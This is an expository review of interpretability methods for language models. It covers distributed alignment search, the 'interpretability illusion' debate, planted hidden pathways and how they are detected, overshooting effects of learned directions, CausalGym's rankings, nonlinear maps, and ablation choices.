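Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using the task described earlier in which the model continues "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave the ball to" with "Ann", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had previously traced how the model does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether to ignore the first or second name, and heads in later layers use it to choose which name to copy. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

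This MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the activations within it have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in these hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The source sentence had the two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make the model answer with the repeated name. They measured the model's preference for the original name as the difference between the two names' scores, then calculated the percentage of that preference each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the repeated name on average.

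| What the swap copies | Preference removed | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

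The MLP results fit the two-coordinate example. Copying all the hidden units slightly strengthened the original answer, while copying only one direction removed almost half of the preference for it. Removing the direction's null-space part, which has no effect on its own, eliminated most of this reduction. The direction's two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split (0.71 each) that gives the largest effect.

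The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. It also resembled a direction that Makelov and colleagues calculated from the name-copying heads without training on the model's answers. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

To test whether the MLP still stores the order of the names in a way that whole-state patching misses, Makelov and colleagues gave a copy of the layer random weights, trained a direction in its hidden units, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was even larger than before, although a random layer can't have learned anything about names. They conclude that such directions probably exist in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. The hidden units still vary with the variable, and the output matrix can write to the direction that the later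 component reads.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but this stopped working without the direction's null-space part, and copying the whole hidden layer had almost no effect. Another method, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing one MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction, and this again depended on the direction's null-space part. This may explain why ROME can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. That may not matter to someone who only wants the model to answer "Rome", but the edit's success doesn't show where the model keeps the fact.

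### The reply from the developers of DAS

All five developers of DAS helped write a response, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion". Natural states vary in many directions, and nothing forces this variation to avoid the null space of later layers, so even a direction the network really uses will usually have a null-space part.

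Wu and colleagues use the third unit of the three-unit network as their example. This unit carries the signal by design. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use only the second part to swap a value of 5 into a run with input 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Under Makelov and colleagues' test, the correct direction would therefore count as an illusion.

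That result depends on leaving the remaining part at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues' test swaps along the line that this part spans, which rescales it to length 1 and makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect after rescaling. This network's output depends on only one direction, so both candidates become the same direction once their null-space parts are removed, and the test can't distinguish them with or without rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 directions.

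Wu and colleagues also argue that the direction in GPT-2's MLP is too weak to explain anything. Swapping it changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets about 92% of these sentences right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. They warn that the score-based measure can exaggerate small effects. For example, a swap that lowered the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the model's preference without changing its answer.

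In GPT-2, however, the right name was typically about 33 times as probable as the wrong one before the edit, and removing 46.7% of the score difference would reduce this to about 6 times. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the signal for name order, so changing one component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may just make the model repeat the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

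The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order, IIA was 11% just before layer 8, 48% for the output of the layer's attention heads, 4% in the MLP and about 70% in the residual stream after the layer. These figures fit the earlier account of where the signal comes from. The groups disagree about what to call the effect in the MLP. One reading is that the MLP contains two directions that carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, and that the swap changes only one. Wu and colleagues would consider this a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues find this reading less plausible, and the experiment with random weights supports them, at least in doubting that GPT-2 learned to use the MLP in this way.

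Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, co-authored the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The original paper recommends applying DAS to the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it. It also recommends checking the result with more than the model's answers.

### Why swaps leave the natural states

The state (0, 1) in the two-coordinate example is off-distribution, because the second coordinate is 0 on every ordinary input. Grant and colleagues, who gave the disc example, prove that some swaps will produce off-distribution states unless the natural states have a very particular shape.

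If swaps never leave the set of natural states, that set must contain every combination of the coordinate values found in natural states. We can build any such combination by starting with a state that has the first value and copying in the others one at a time from states that have them, without ever leaving the set. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, it must be a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The argument also works for DAS, with the rotated coordinates in place of the original ones.

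The proof shows only that some swaps produce states outside the natural ones. The three methods that Grant and colleagues found to do this in practice were mean-difference edits and SAE reconstructions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Boundless DAS on the price task. They measured the earth mover's distance between the resulting states and natural ones, which is roughly the average distance the states in one set would have to move to match the other, and compared it with the distance between two sets of natural states. The SAE result came from encoding states and rebuilding them, without changing any features.

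### Harmless and pernicious differences

Grant and colleagues call a difference harmless if it doesn't matter for the claim the experiment is meant to support. The simplest case is adding a vector from the null space of the next layer's weights. Another is when later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate. A swap might then combine a value of 0.5 with other values that normally occur only alongside 3, but the output is the same because both numbers are positive.

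A difference is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that the experiment doesn't detect. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units, whose sum must be positive for the network to answer "A":

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

There are two natural states for A and two for B. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds it to both B states:

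| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural states. The second works through unit 1, which is also active for a natural A state.

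Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest point between natural A states. For the first edit, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so the answer is no longer A. They take this to confirm that the hidden unit caused the change. But the second edited state has the same nearest point, so the correction also undoes an edit that used no hidden unit. The point is the average of the two A states, which this network doesn't classify as A, so keeping an edited state between natural states doesn't guarantee a good edit.

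A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, to the network, along with a context signal that favours C. After the first edit, the network still answers A when the signal is weak, but it switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75. For the natural A states, the signal would have to exceed at least 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only with weak signals would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing edits in varied contexts, although no experiment can cover all of them.

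### Training swaps to produce natural states

The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues corrects a state after an edit. Grant and colleagues instead change how DAS learns the edit, by adding a counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they find natural states that have all the values the edited state should have, and average them to get a target h_CL. If the edit should make the subject plural and leave the tense past, for example, the target would be the average of natural states with plural subjects and past tense. The extra loss is

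L_CL = ½ |ĥ − h_CL|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. It is small when the edited state is close to the target and points in the same direction. The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε times L_CL.

On the price task, few of the existing prompts had exactly the right combination of values, so Grant and colleagues generated more. With small values of ε, the edited states moved closer to natural ones while IIA stayed about the same. The original subspace search had therefore allowed more distortion than necessary.

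They also tried the loss on a small network that sorts artificial states into ten classes. The classes form a grid with two values of one variable and five of the other, and 16 further entries contain only noise. Here they applied the loss only to the subspaces that carry the variables, and used it instead of the DAS loss:

| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
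| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The scores for the two methods are nearly equal, but the new loss did better by a larger margin when a subspace trained on one group of classes was tested on another group with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, IIA on the new classes fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation. The runs also used different losses, so this correlation doesn't prove that the distance itself caused the fall.

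The method requires natural examples of the intended combination, labelled for every variable in the program, so it couldn't supply a target for a city in both Japan and Europe. It also reduces both harmless and pernicious differences, and Grant and colleagues stress that a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

### Pathways with an off switch

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway, so in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are") and gender ("The king from Paris said that" should be followed by "he").

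Each of their added units computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer at the last token and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the highest reading that any of the task's prompts produced, so the unit is always zero on those prompts. An edit can push the reading above b, and the unit then changes the model's preference between the two answers. Liu and Chen ran each edit with the added pathways on and off. If an edit gave the intended answer only when they were on, it had succeeded by the wrong route.

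The first of the four types of pathway used new units that wrote directly to the output. The other three sent the signal through one, 64 or 128 existing neurons. In the 128-neuron type, each neuron had to stay within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

The experiments covered 1,405,500 edits, including whole-state swaps, mean-difference edits and several versions of DAS. Many edits were much stronger than a normal swap, and some mean-difference edits added as much as five times the difference between the classes. The overall share of wrong-route successes is therefore a poor guide to their frequency in ordinary practice, but there were enough of them to test detection methods.

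### Distance at the edited site

An obvious way to detect a wrong-route success is to measure how unusual the edited state is. Liu and Chen measured its distance to the nearest natural state and its distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states (local PCA). They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that the measure is higher for a randomly chosen wrong-route success than for a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5.

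On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway, so wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. On verb agreement, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the ordinary route often needs a larger change. This may depend partly on how strong they made the pathways.

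The distances contained some information when failed edits were included. Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying edits in which the pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. But researchers draw conclusions mainly from successful edits, and among those this distance was useless or misleading. Pulling an edited state closer to natural ones may therefore leave a hidden pathway active.

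Grant and colleagues proposed a better-motivated test, which adds the unnatural part of an edited state to other natural states and checks whether the outputs change. In Liu and Chen's experiments, the test's AUROC among successful edits varied from 0.23 to 0.87, so it isn't reliable either.

### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the edit:

1. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token on natural prompts that lead to that answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
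2. Run the model with the edit and note how strongly it prefers its answer.
3. Run it again, but force every neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values.
4. Divide the lost preference by the typical preference on natural prompts.

Suppose the model normally scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one. After an edit, it scores "are" 5 points higher, but only 1 point higher with the neurons clamped. The test result is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, which means that unusual activity contributed as much as the model's normal margin. A change that has no effect on later layers would score 0. The test doesn't require knowledge of the planted pathways.

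For the three types of pathway that push individual neurons out of range, the AUROC among successful edits was between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These scores are high partly by construction, because a new unit that is always zero on natural prompts has a normal range of exactly zero, so clamping it to that range is almost the same as switching the pathway off.

The fourth type is a harder test because no neuron leaves its range, so there is little to clamp. In the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Liu and Chen then tried adding a step before clamping, in which they replaced each layer's activity with the nearest point on a flat surface fitted to similar natural activity. This step can remove unusual combinations. It raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but on gender the AUROC was still only 0.48 in Qwen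 and 0.57 in GPT-2.

Individual results were also unstable, so the averages over many experiments are more trustworthy. Repeating one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics card lowered the number of wrong-route successes from 246 to 66 and the AUROC of the clamping test from 0.86 to 0.76.

### How often DAS takes the planted route

DAS trained on a model with planted pathways often learned to use them. The table gives the share of its successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the preference, for the three types that push neurons out of range:

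| Model | Gender | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Training optimizes DAS only for the right answer, so DAS uses whichever route is easier. Liu and Chen attribute the low figures for verb agreement in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal for grammatical number.

DAS could find directions that activated the pathways even when it was trained without them. Liu and Chen learned directions in the unmodified Pythia models, then applied them at varying strengths, up to four times a normal swap. On the gender task, 39 to 63% of the successful edits relied on these pathways. A good direction can therefore give the right answer by the wrong route if the edit is too strong.

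A restricted version of DAS, which could not use the 32 main directions of variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found, still succeeded in 8 to 26% of cases on the gender task. At least 76% of those successes depended mainly on the planted pathways.

In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers largely fixed ordinary DAS. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of DAS's successes that relied on the planted pathways from nearly 100% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, and at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still relied on those pathways. The penalty can't make an edit work by the right route if the genuine direction is unavailable.

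### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

These results show that DAS will use a convenient hidden pathway if there is one. To find out whether real models contain such pathways, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. For every model except Pythia-1.4B, they also included the task of completing a sentence with the right name.

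For whole-state swaps, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes exceeded this threshold in any model and task. Restricted DAS gave similar results in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, when restricted DAS had to avoid only one main direction of variation and the direction from ordinary DAS, none of its 2,232 successes across the three tasks exceeded the threshold. This is probably because the models spread the genuine signal over more directions than restricted DAS had to avoid.

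Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes of restricted DAS (32%) exceeded the threshold when one main direction was barred, and 47 of 155 (30%) did when four were. On gender, the figures were 14% and 12%. All these cases came from edits to the last token at layer 20 that pushed neurons active on ordinary inputs beyond their normal range. Restricted DAS succeeded in only about 6% of attempts at verb agreement, so the suspicious cases made up about 2% of those attempts. Without an off switch, Liu and Chen can't confirm that these edits used a wrong route, and later layers may also have reacted to the clamping itself.

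The low figures for ordinary edits are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. With the same threshold, the test caught 80 to 94% of wrong-route successes when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position. The results don't show how often DAS finds misleading directions in the hidden units of an MLP, because all the edits were to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had found DAS more trustworthy.

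## How much of the effect comes from training the edit?

Swapping a learned subspace often has a larger effect than whole-state patching, even though it copies only part of the state. In the name-order experiment on GPT-2, copying the whole residual stream removed 123.6% of the preference for the original name, while copying one direction learned with DAS removed 140.7%. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that swapping a single DAS direction for sentiment at every position of a layer had 109.8% of the effect of changing the text. Copying everything at those positions has exactly 100% of that effect. The size of an effect therefore doesn't measure how much a direction contributes to the network's computation, because by that measure part of the state would contribute more than all of it.

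### Why a part can exceed the whole

Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz explain this puzzle in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). They measure an edit by z, the source answer's score minus the base answer's score. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z for a small change in each entry. Copying the whole state then changes z by about w·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by about

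effect(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

These formulas are first-order approximations, so they are accurate as long as the gradient hardly changes between the two states. The separate effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, so the effect of one part can exceed the total only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose that w = (1, 1) and Δ = (3, −1). Copying the whole state changes z by 3 − 1 = 2, but copying the first coordinate alone changes it by 3:

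| Direction copied | Effect | Effect of the perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient, (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 0 |
| State change, (0.95, −0.32) | 2 | 0 |
| Halfway between gradient and state change, (0.97, 0.23) | 3.24 | −1.24 |

No direction has a larger effect than the last one, which gives ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). This is larger than w·Δ unless the gradient w and the state change Δ point the same way.

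In the first row, the source has a lower second coordinate, so the network itself moves the answer back. But an excess can also occur without a second variable that works against the first. For example, in the previous section's two-coordinate network with a dormant direction, the inputs differ in only one coordinate, with Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1). The misleading direction is again halfway between the gradient and the state change.

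If all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state, where θ is the angle between that direction and the average state change. At 60 degrees, it is 1.5 times the effect of the whole state.

### What the loss rewards

DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, which reaches zero only when the edited run gives the source input's answer with certainty. The model is usually less certain than that even when it reads the source input itself, so a stronger effect still lowers the loss after the edit has matched the effect of swapping in the whole state.

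To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS with different losses from the same random starting directions. One alternative was a squared error that is zero when the edit changes z exactly as much as changing the input does. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, names and facts about cities.

The first test used the last state before the model computes its word scores. The model's answer depends only on this state, so copying it has exactly the same effect as changing the input. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the natural effect. When it was trained with squared error, the median distance from the natural effect was 3.0%. The loss from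 a later method, Concept DAS, gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times the natural effect.

The angle also predicted the largest effect an edit could have. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the natural effect. The predictions were typically within 2 to 6% of the largest effect that a direct search found.

A second variable could still have caused part of the excess. Some verb-agreement pairs changed the subject's word as well as its number, from "minister" to "senators", and the new word might have shifted the answer back toward the original. But the excess was about the same in pairs that changed only the number. DAS exceeded the natural effect in all 84 combinations of model and task.

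At most places inside a network, copying the whole state has only part of the effect of changing the input, so one has to measure how large that part is. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence part in their six smallest models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them (90%). When they trained DAS with squared error to match the effect of changing the input, it still overshot. When they trained it to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, it came close to that effect.

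That last result is unsurprising, since training optimized for it, and it doesn't show that DAS found the right direction. In the table above, the gradient and the state change are 63 degrees apart, yet both have an effect of exactly 2. The experiments show that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the loss, so a larger effect alone is not better evidence that a direction carries the variable.

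### A check in three steps

Much of the excess over whole-state patching comes from attention. A learned direction can make the last position attend strongly to the edited token even where copying the whole state would leave that attention low. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights at their values from the base run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

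They illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The edit should change the answer from "great" to "terrible". The numbers are fractions of the effect of changing the whole review, averaged over 100 pairs:

| Edited state | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
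| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Judged by DAS alone, "cherished" at layer 10 would seem more important than "sweet" at layer 8. Whole-state patching gives the opposite order.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check that takes at most five forward passes per test pair:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. Measure also how much the place adds when one patches it together with another part of the sentence, and use whichever context gives the larger effect.
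2. Divide the learned effect by this number. Attribute any excess to the choice of direction, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, don't take a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also recommend always freezing attention. At 4,300 of the places they tested, DAS had a significant effect and whole-state patching had none, although most of these effects were small (median 0.04).

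The check measures only the size of an effect, so the misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network would pass, because it has the same effect as the whole state. An excess also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the direction in GPT-2's residual stream did well on their other tests. Whole-state patching is a poor reference when the source differs in several variables that affect the answer, because it copies all of them.

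If whole-state patching already gives the right answer for every pair, IIA can't show that a direction has a larger effect. A direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

### CausalGym and its ranking

The same problem affects comparisons between methods. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven ways of choosing a single direction to swap, using 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base might be "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The paper uses 400 examples per task for training and 100 for testing.

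The score is the log odds ratio, which is how much the edit changes the log odds of the source's answer. A method's overall score is its best score across parts of the sentence in each layer, averaged over layers. DAS scored highest at every model size. In Pythia-1B it scored 10.74 and a linear probe scored 3.66, so DAS typically multiplied the odds of the source's answer by about 46,000 and the probe by about 39.

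Only DAS trains on the model's answers, so Arora and colleagues added a control task. They kept the sentences but replaced the two correct answers with arbitrary words. In the gender task, for example, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". No grammatical mechanism connects a male subject with "dog", so an effect here reflects the method's flexibility. They subtracted the control score from the original one at each place before choosing the best place in each layer:

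| Method | Score, Pythia-1B | After the control | Score, Pythia-6.9B | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With the control applied, the probe scored higher than DAS in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the outputs. DAS also had an effect in untrained models.

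Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined the published scores and found that DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. They also found that the released code mistakenly swapped the token positions of the base and the source in 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the difference of means and the probes scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they re-ran. The bug therefore explains part of the original gap between DAS and the simpler methods, and most of the rest seems to be DAS's excess over whole-state patching.

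Some of CausalGym's other findings hold up better. Arora and colleagues traced how Pythia-1B uses the "No" in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" to predict "any" rather than "some". The information moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", then to "landed". Whole-state patching shows the same path. The main difference is that DAS still has an effect at "No" in layers where copying the whole state does almost nothing.

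The sentiment score of 109.8% is less certain. A new run of the original code gave 114.7%, with an error range of 85% to 137%, so the true value may not exceed 100%.

### Can any network be matched with any program?

All the edits so far in this section swap a straight direction. Denis Sutter and colleagues consider what happens without that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They allow any invertible map from a layer's state to a new set of coordinates. As in DAS, one swaps some of the new coordinates and maps the result back. They prove that some map of this kind gives a perfect match between a network and any program for its task, under five assumptions:

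1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the program's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The addition example shows the main idea of the proof. The state for 17 + 25 differs from the state for every other problem, so a complicated enough map can identify it. The map writes the carry, 1, into one coordinate and uses the others to record which problem it is. The edit then replaces the carry with the 0 from 30 + 47. The new coordinates represent "17 + 25 with a carry of 0", which no real input produces, so the map can turn them into any state it hasn't already used, including one for which the network outputs 32, as the program predicts. The swap succeeds even if the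 network never computes a carry, because the map contains the program.

Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks to test whether one can learn such maps in practice. In the equality task from the first DAS experiments, linear maps again worked much less well at the third layer. This drop had suggested that the network had combined the two equalities by then. But a nonlinear map was almost perfect at every layer, so that conclusion depends on the assumption that the network encodes the equalities linearly. With a randomly initialised network, the most complex map still had an IIA of over 80%.

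They then used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The program stores which name is repeated and outputs the other. The two smallest models never learn this task. Yet nonlinear maps had an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so they may learn part of the task too.

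A map that stores answers for individual inputs should fail on new ones, and the nonlinear maps did have a low IIA when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary train-test split had not exposed the problem because both sets used the same names.

### What the replies accept

Thomas Icard, one of the developers of DAS, led the writing of *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which accepts the theorem. The paper defends the broad definition, on which a network "implements" any program that some map can match to it, because such a map lets one control the network as the program predicts. But it denies that every such match is explanatory. People usually want an explanation to tell them what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just to account for a fixed list of answers.

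The paper gives the example of a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes matches a pair of faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A variable that holds "same" only for faces would not represent sameness in general. A network that checks whether a price lies between two bounds should likewise use the same variables for Canadian dollars and Turkish lira. The paper cites work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on such variants.

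On this view, linearity is useful if it keeps the map close to how the network works, but it isn't guaranteed to do so. For example, the days of the week form a ring in Llama's states, and the right map for such a variable may be curved. Sutter and colleagues similarly suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

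I find the reply persuasive about what a good explanation needs, but it makes the test more demanding.

### Does a successful edit show where a concept is?

Researchers also use edits to argue that a concept is located in a particular part of a network. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, uses probes to select the 16 heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones and adds a fixed vector to each head's output. These fixed-vector edits worked much better on the selected heads than on 16 random sets of 16 heads, where they often had no noticeable effect.

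However, the vectors come from the same states as the probes, so they may be poor edits for heads where the probes do badly. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edit adds a learned vector to the chosen heads, with a strength that depends on the current state, and is trained with a loss that favours true answers over false ones. They judged the results by multiplying scores for truthfulness and informativeness.

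At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning all the attention layers. But it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five also matched the fine-tuned model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If editing any of several unrelated heads makes the model truthful, success at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

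Each single-head edit writes to only one head, but the formula for its strength uses the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit can respond to information that the chosen head doesn't contain. This doesn't justify the original inference, because the edits at the selected heads also used all 32 outputs. The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection with how the model judges answers it is given.

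*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raised the related concern that successfully editing a fact at a suggested place doesn't show that the place is necessary or the best one to edit. Only a comparison with other places can show that.

### Restrictions and controls

Choosing the direction without using the model's answers is one way to avoid rewarding an excess. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests inside the network, excluding the names task, the difference of means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect, although it was also untrained. The excess over whole-state patching therefore comes from the direction itself, and training on the answers tends to find such directions.

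When training is necessary, the right control depends on the claim:

| Claim | Useful control | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses this place | Whole-state patching at the same place | A wrong direction with an effect of the right size |
| One method finds the variable better than another | The same training with arbitrary answers | An excess at one particular place |
| The network computes the program's variable | A linear map, tested on new names, values and wordings | A variable that the network encodes along a curve |
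| The concept is located here and not elsewhere | Equally well-trained edits at random places | Copies of the concept at several places |

An untrained network is a useful baseline for the third claim, and the comparison works best on new inputs. In the price task, the rotation trained for Alpaca still worked with new price bounds, but the one trained for a randomly initialised model did not.

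## How do counterfactual edits compare with ablation?

Ablation removes a variable to test whether a behaviour needs it, while a counterfactual edit changes the variable to test whether the behaviour follows its value. The two can give different results. Suppose that three imaginary models all continue "The boy with the keys" with "opens":

| How the model works | After ablating number | After setting number to plural |
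|---|---|---|
| Reads number, and picks the singular form if there is none | "opens" | "open" |
| Reads number, and guesses if there is none | "opens" or "open" | "open" |
| Ignores number, but breaks down after any large change to the state | An unrelated word | An unrelated word |

In the first model, ablation misses a variable that the model uses, because the default answer happens to be right. In the third, accuracy drops only because of damage. An edit tests a more specific prediction, such as "opens" changing to "open", and damage alone rarely produces that change. But if the test compares only the two verb forms, damage can favour the predicted one by chance.

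### What to put in place of the old value

The effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Suppose that a component outputs 11 for singular subjects and 9 for plural ones, and that later layers turn its output a into log odds of 4(a − 10) in favour of "opens" over "open". If 70% of subjects are singular, the common choices do the following:

| Replacement | New output | Probability of "opens" | Average loss |
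|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | almost 0% | 27.6 |
| The value from a random input | 11 or 9 | 98% or 2%, whatever the subject | 1.62 |
| The mean | 10.4 | 83% | 0.59 |
| The constant with the lowest loss | 10.2 | 69% | 0.53 |

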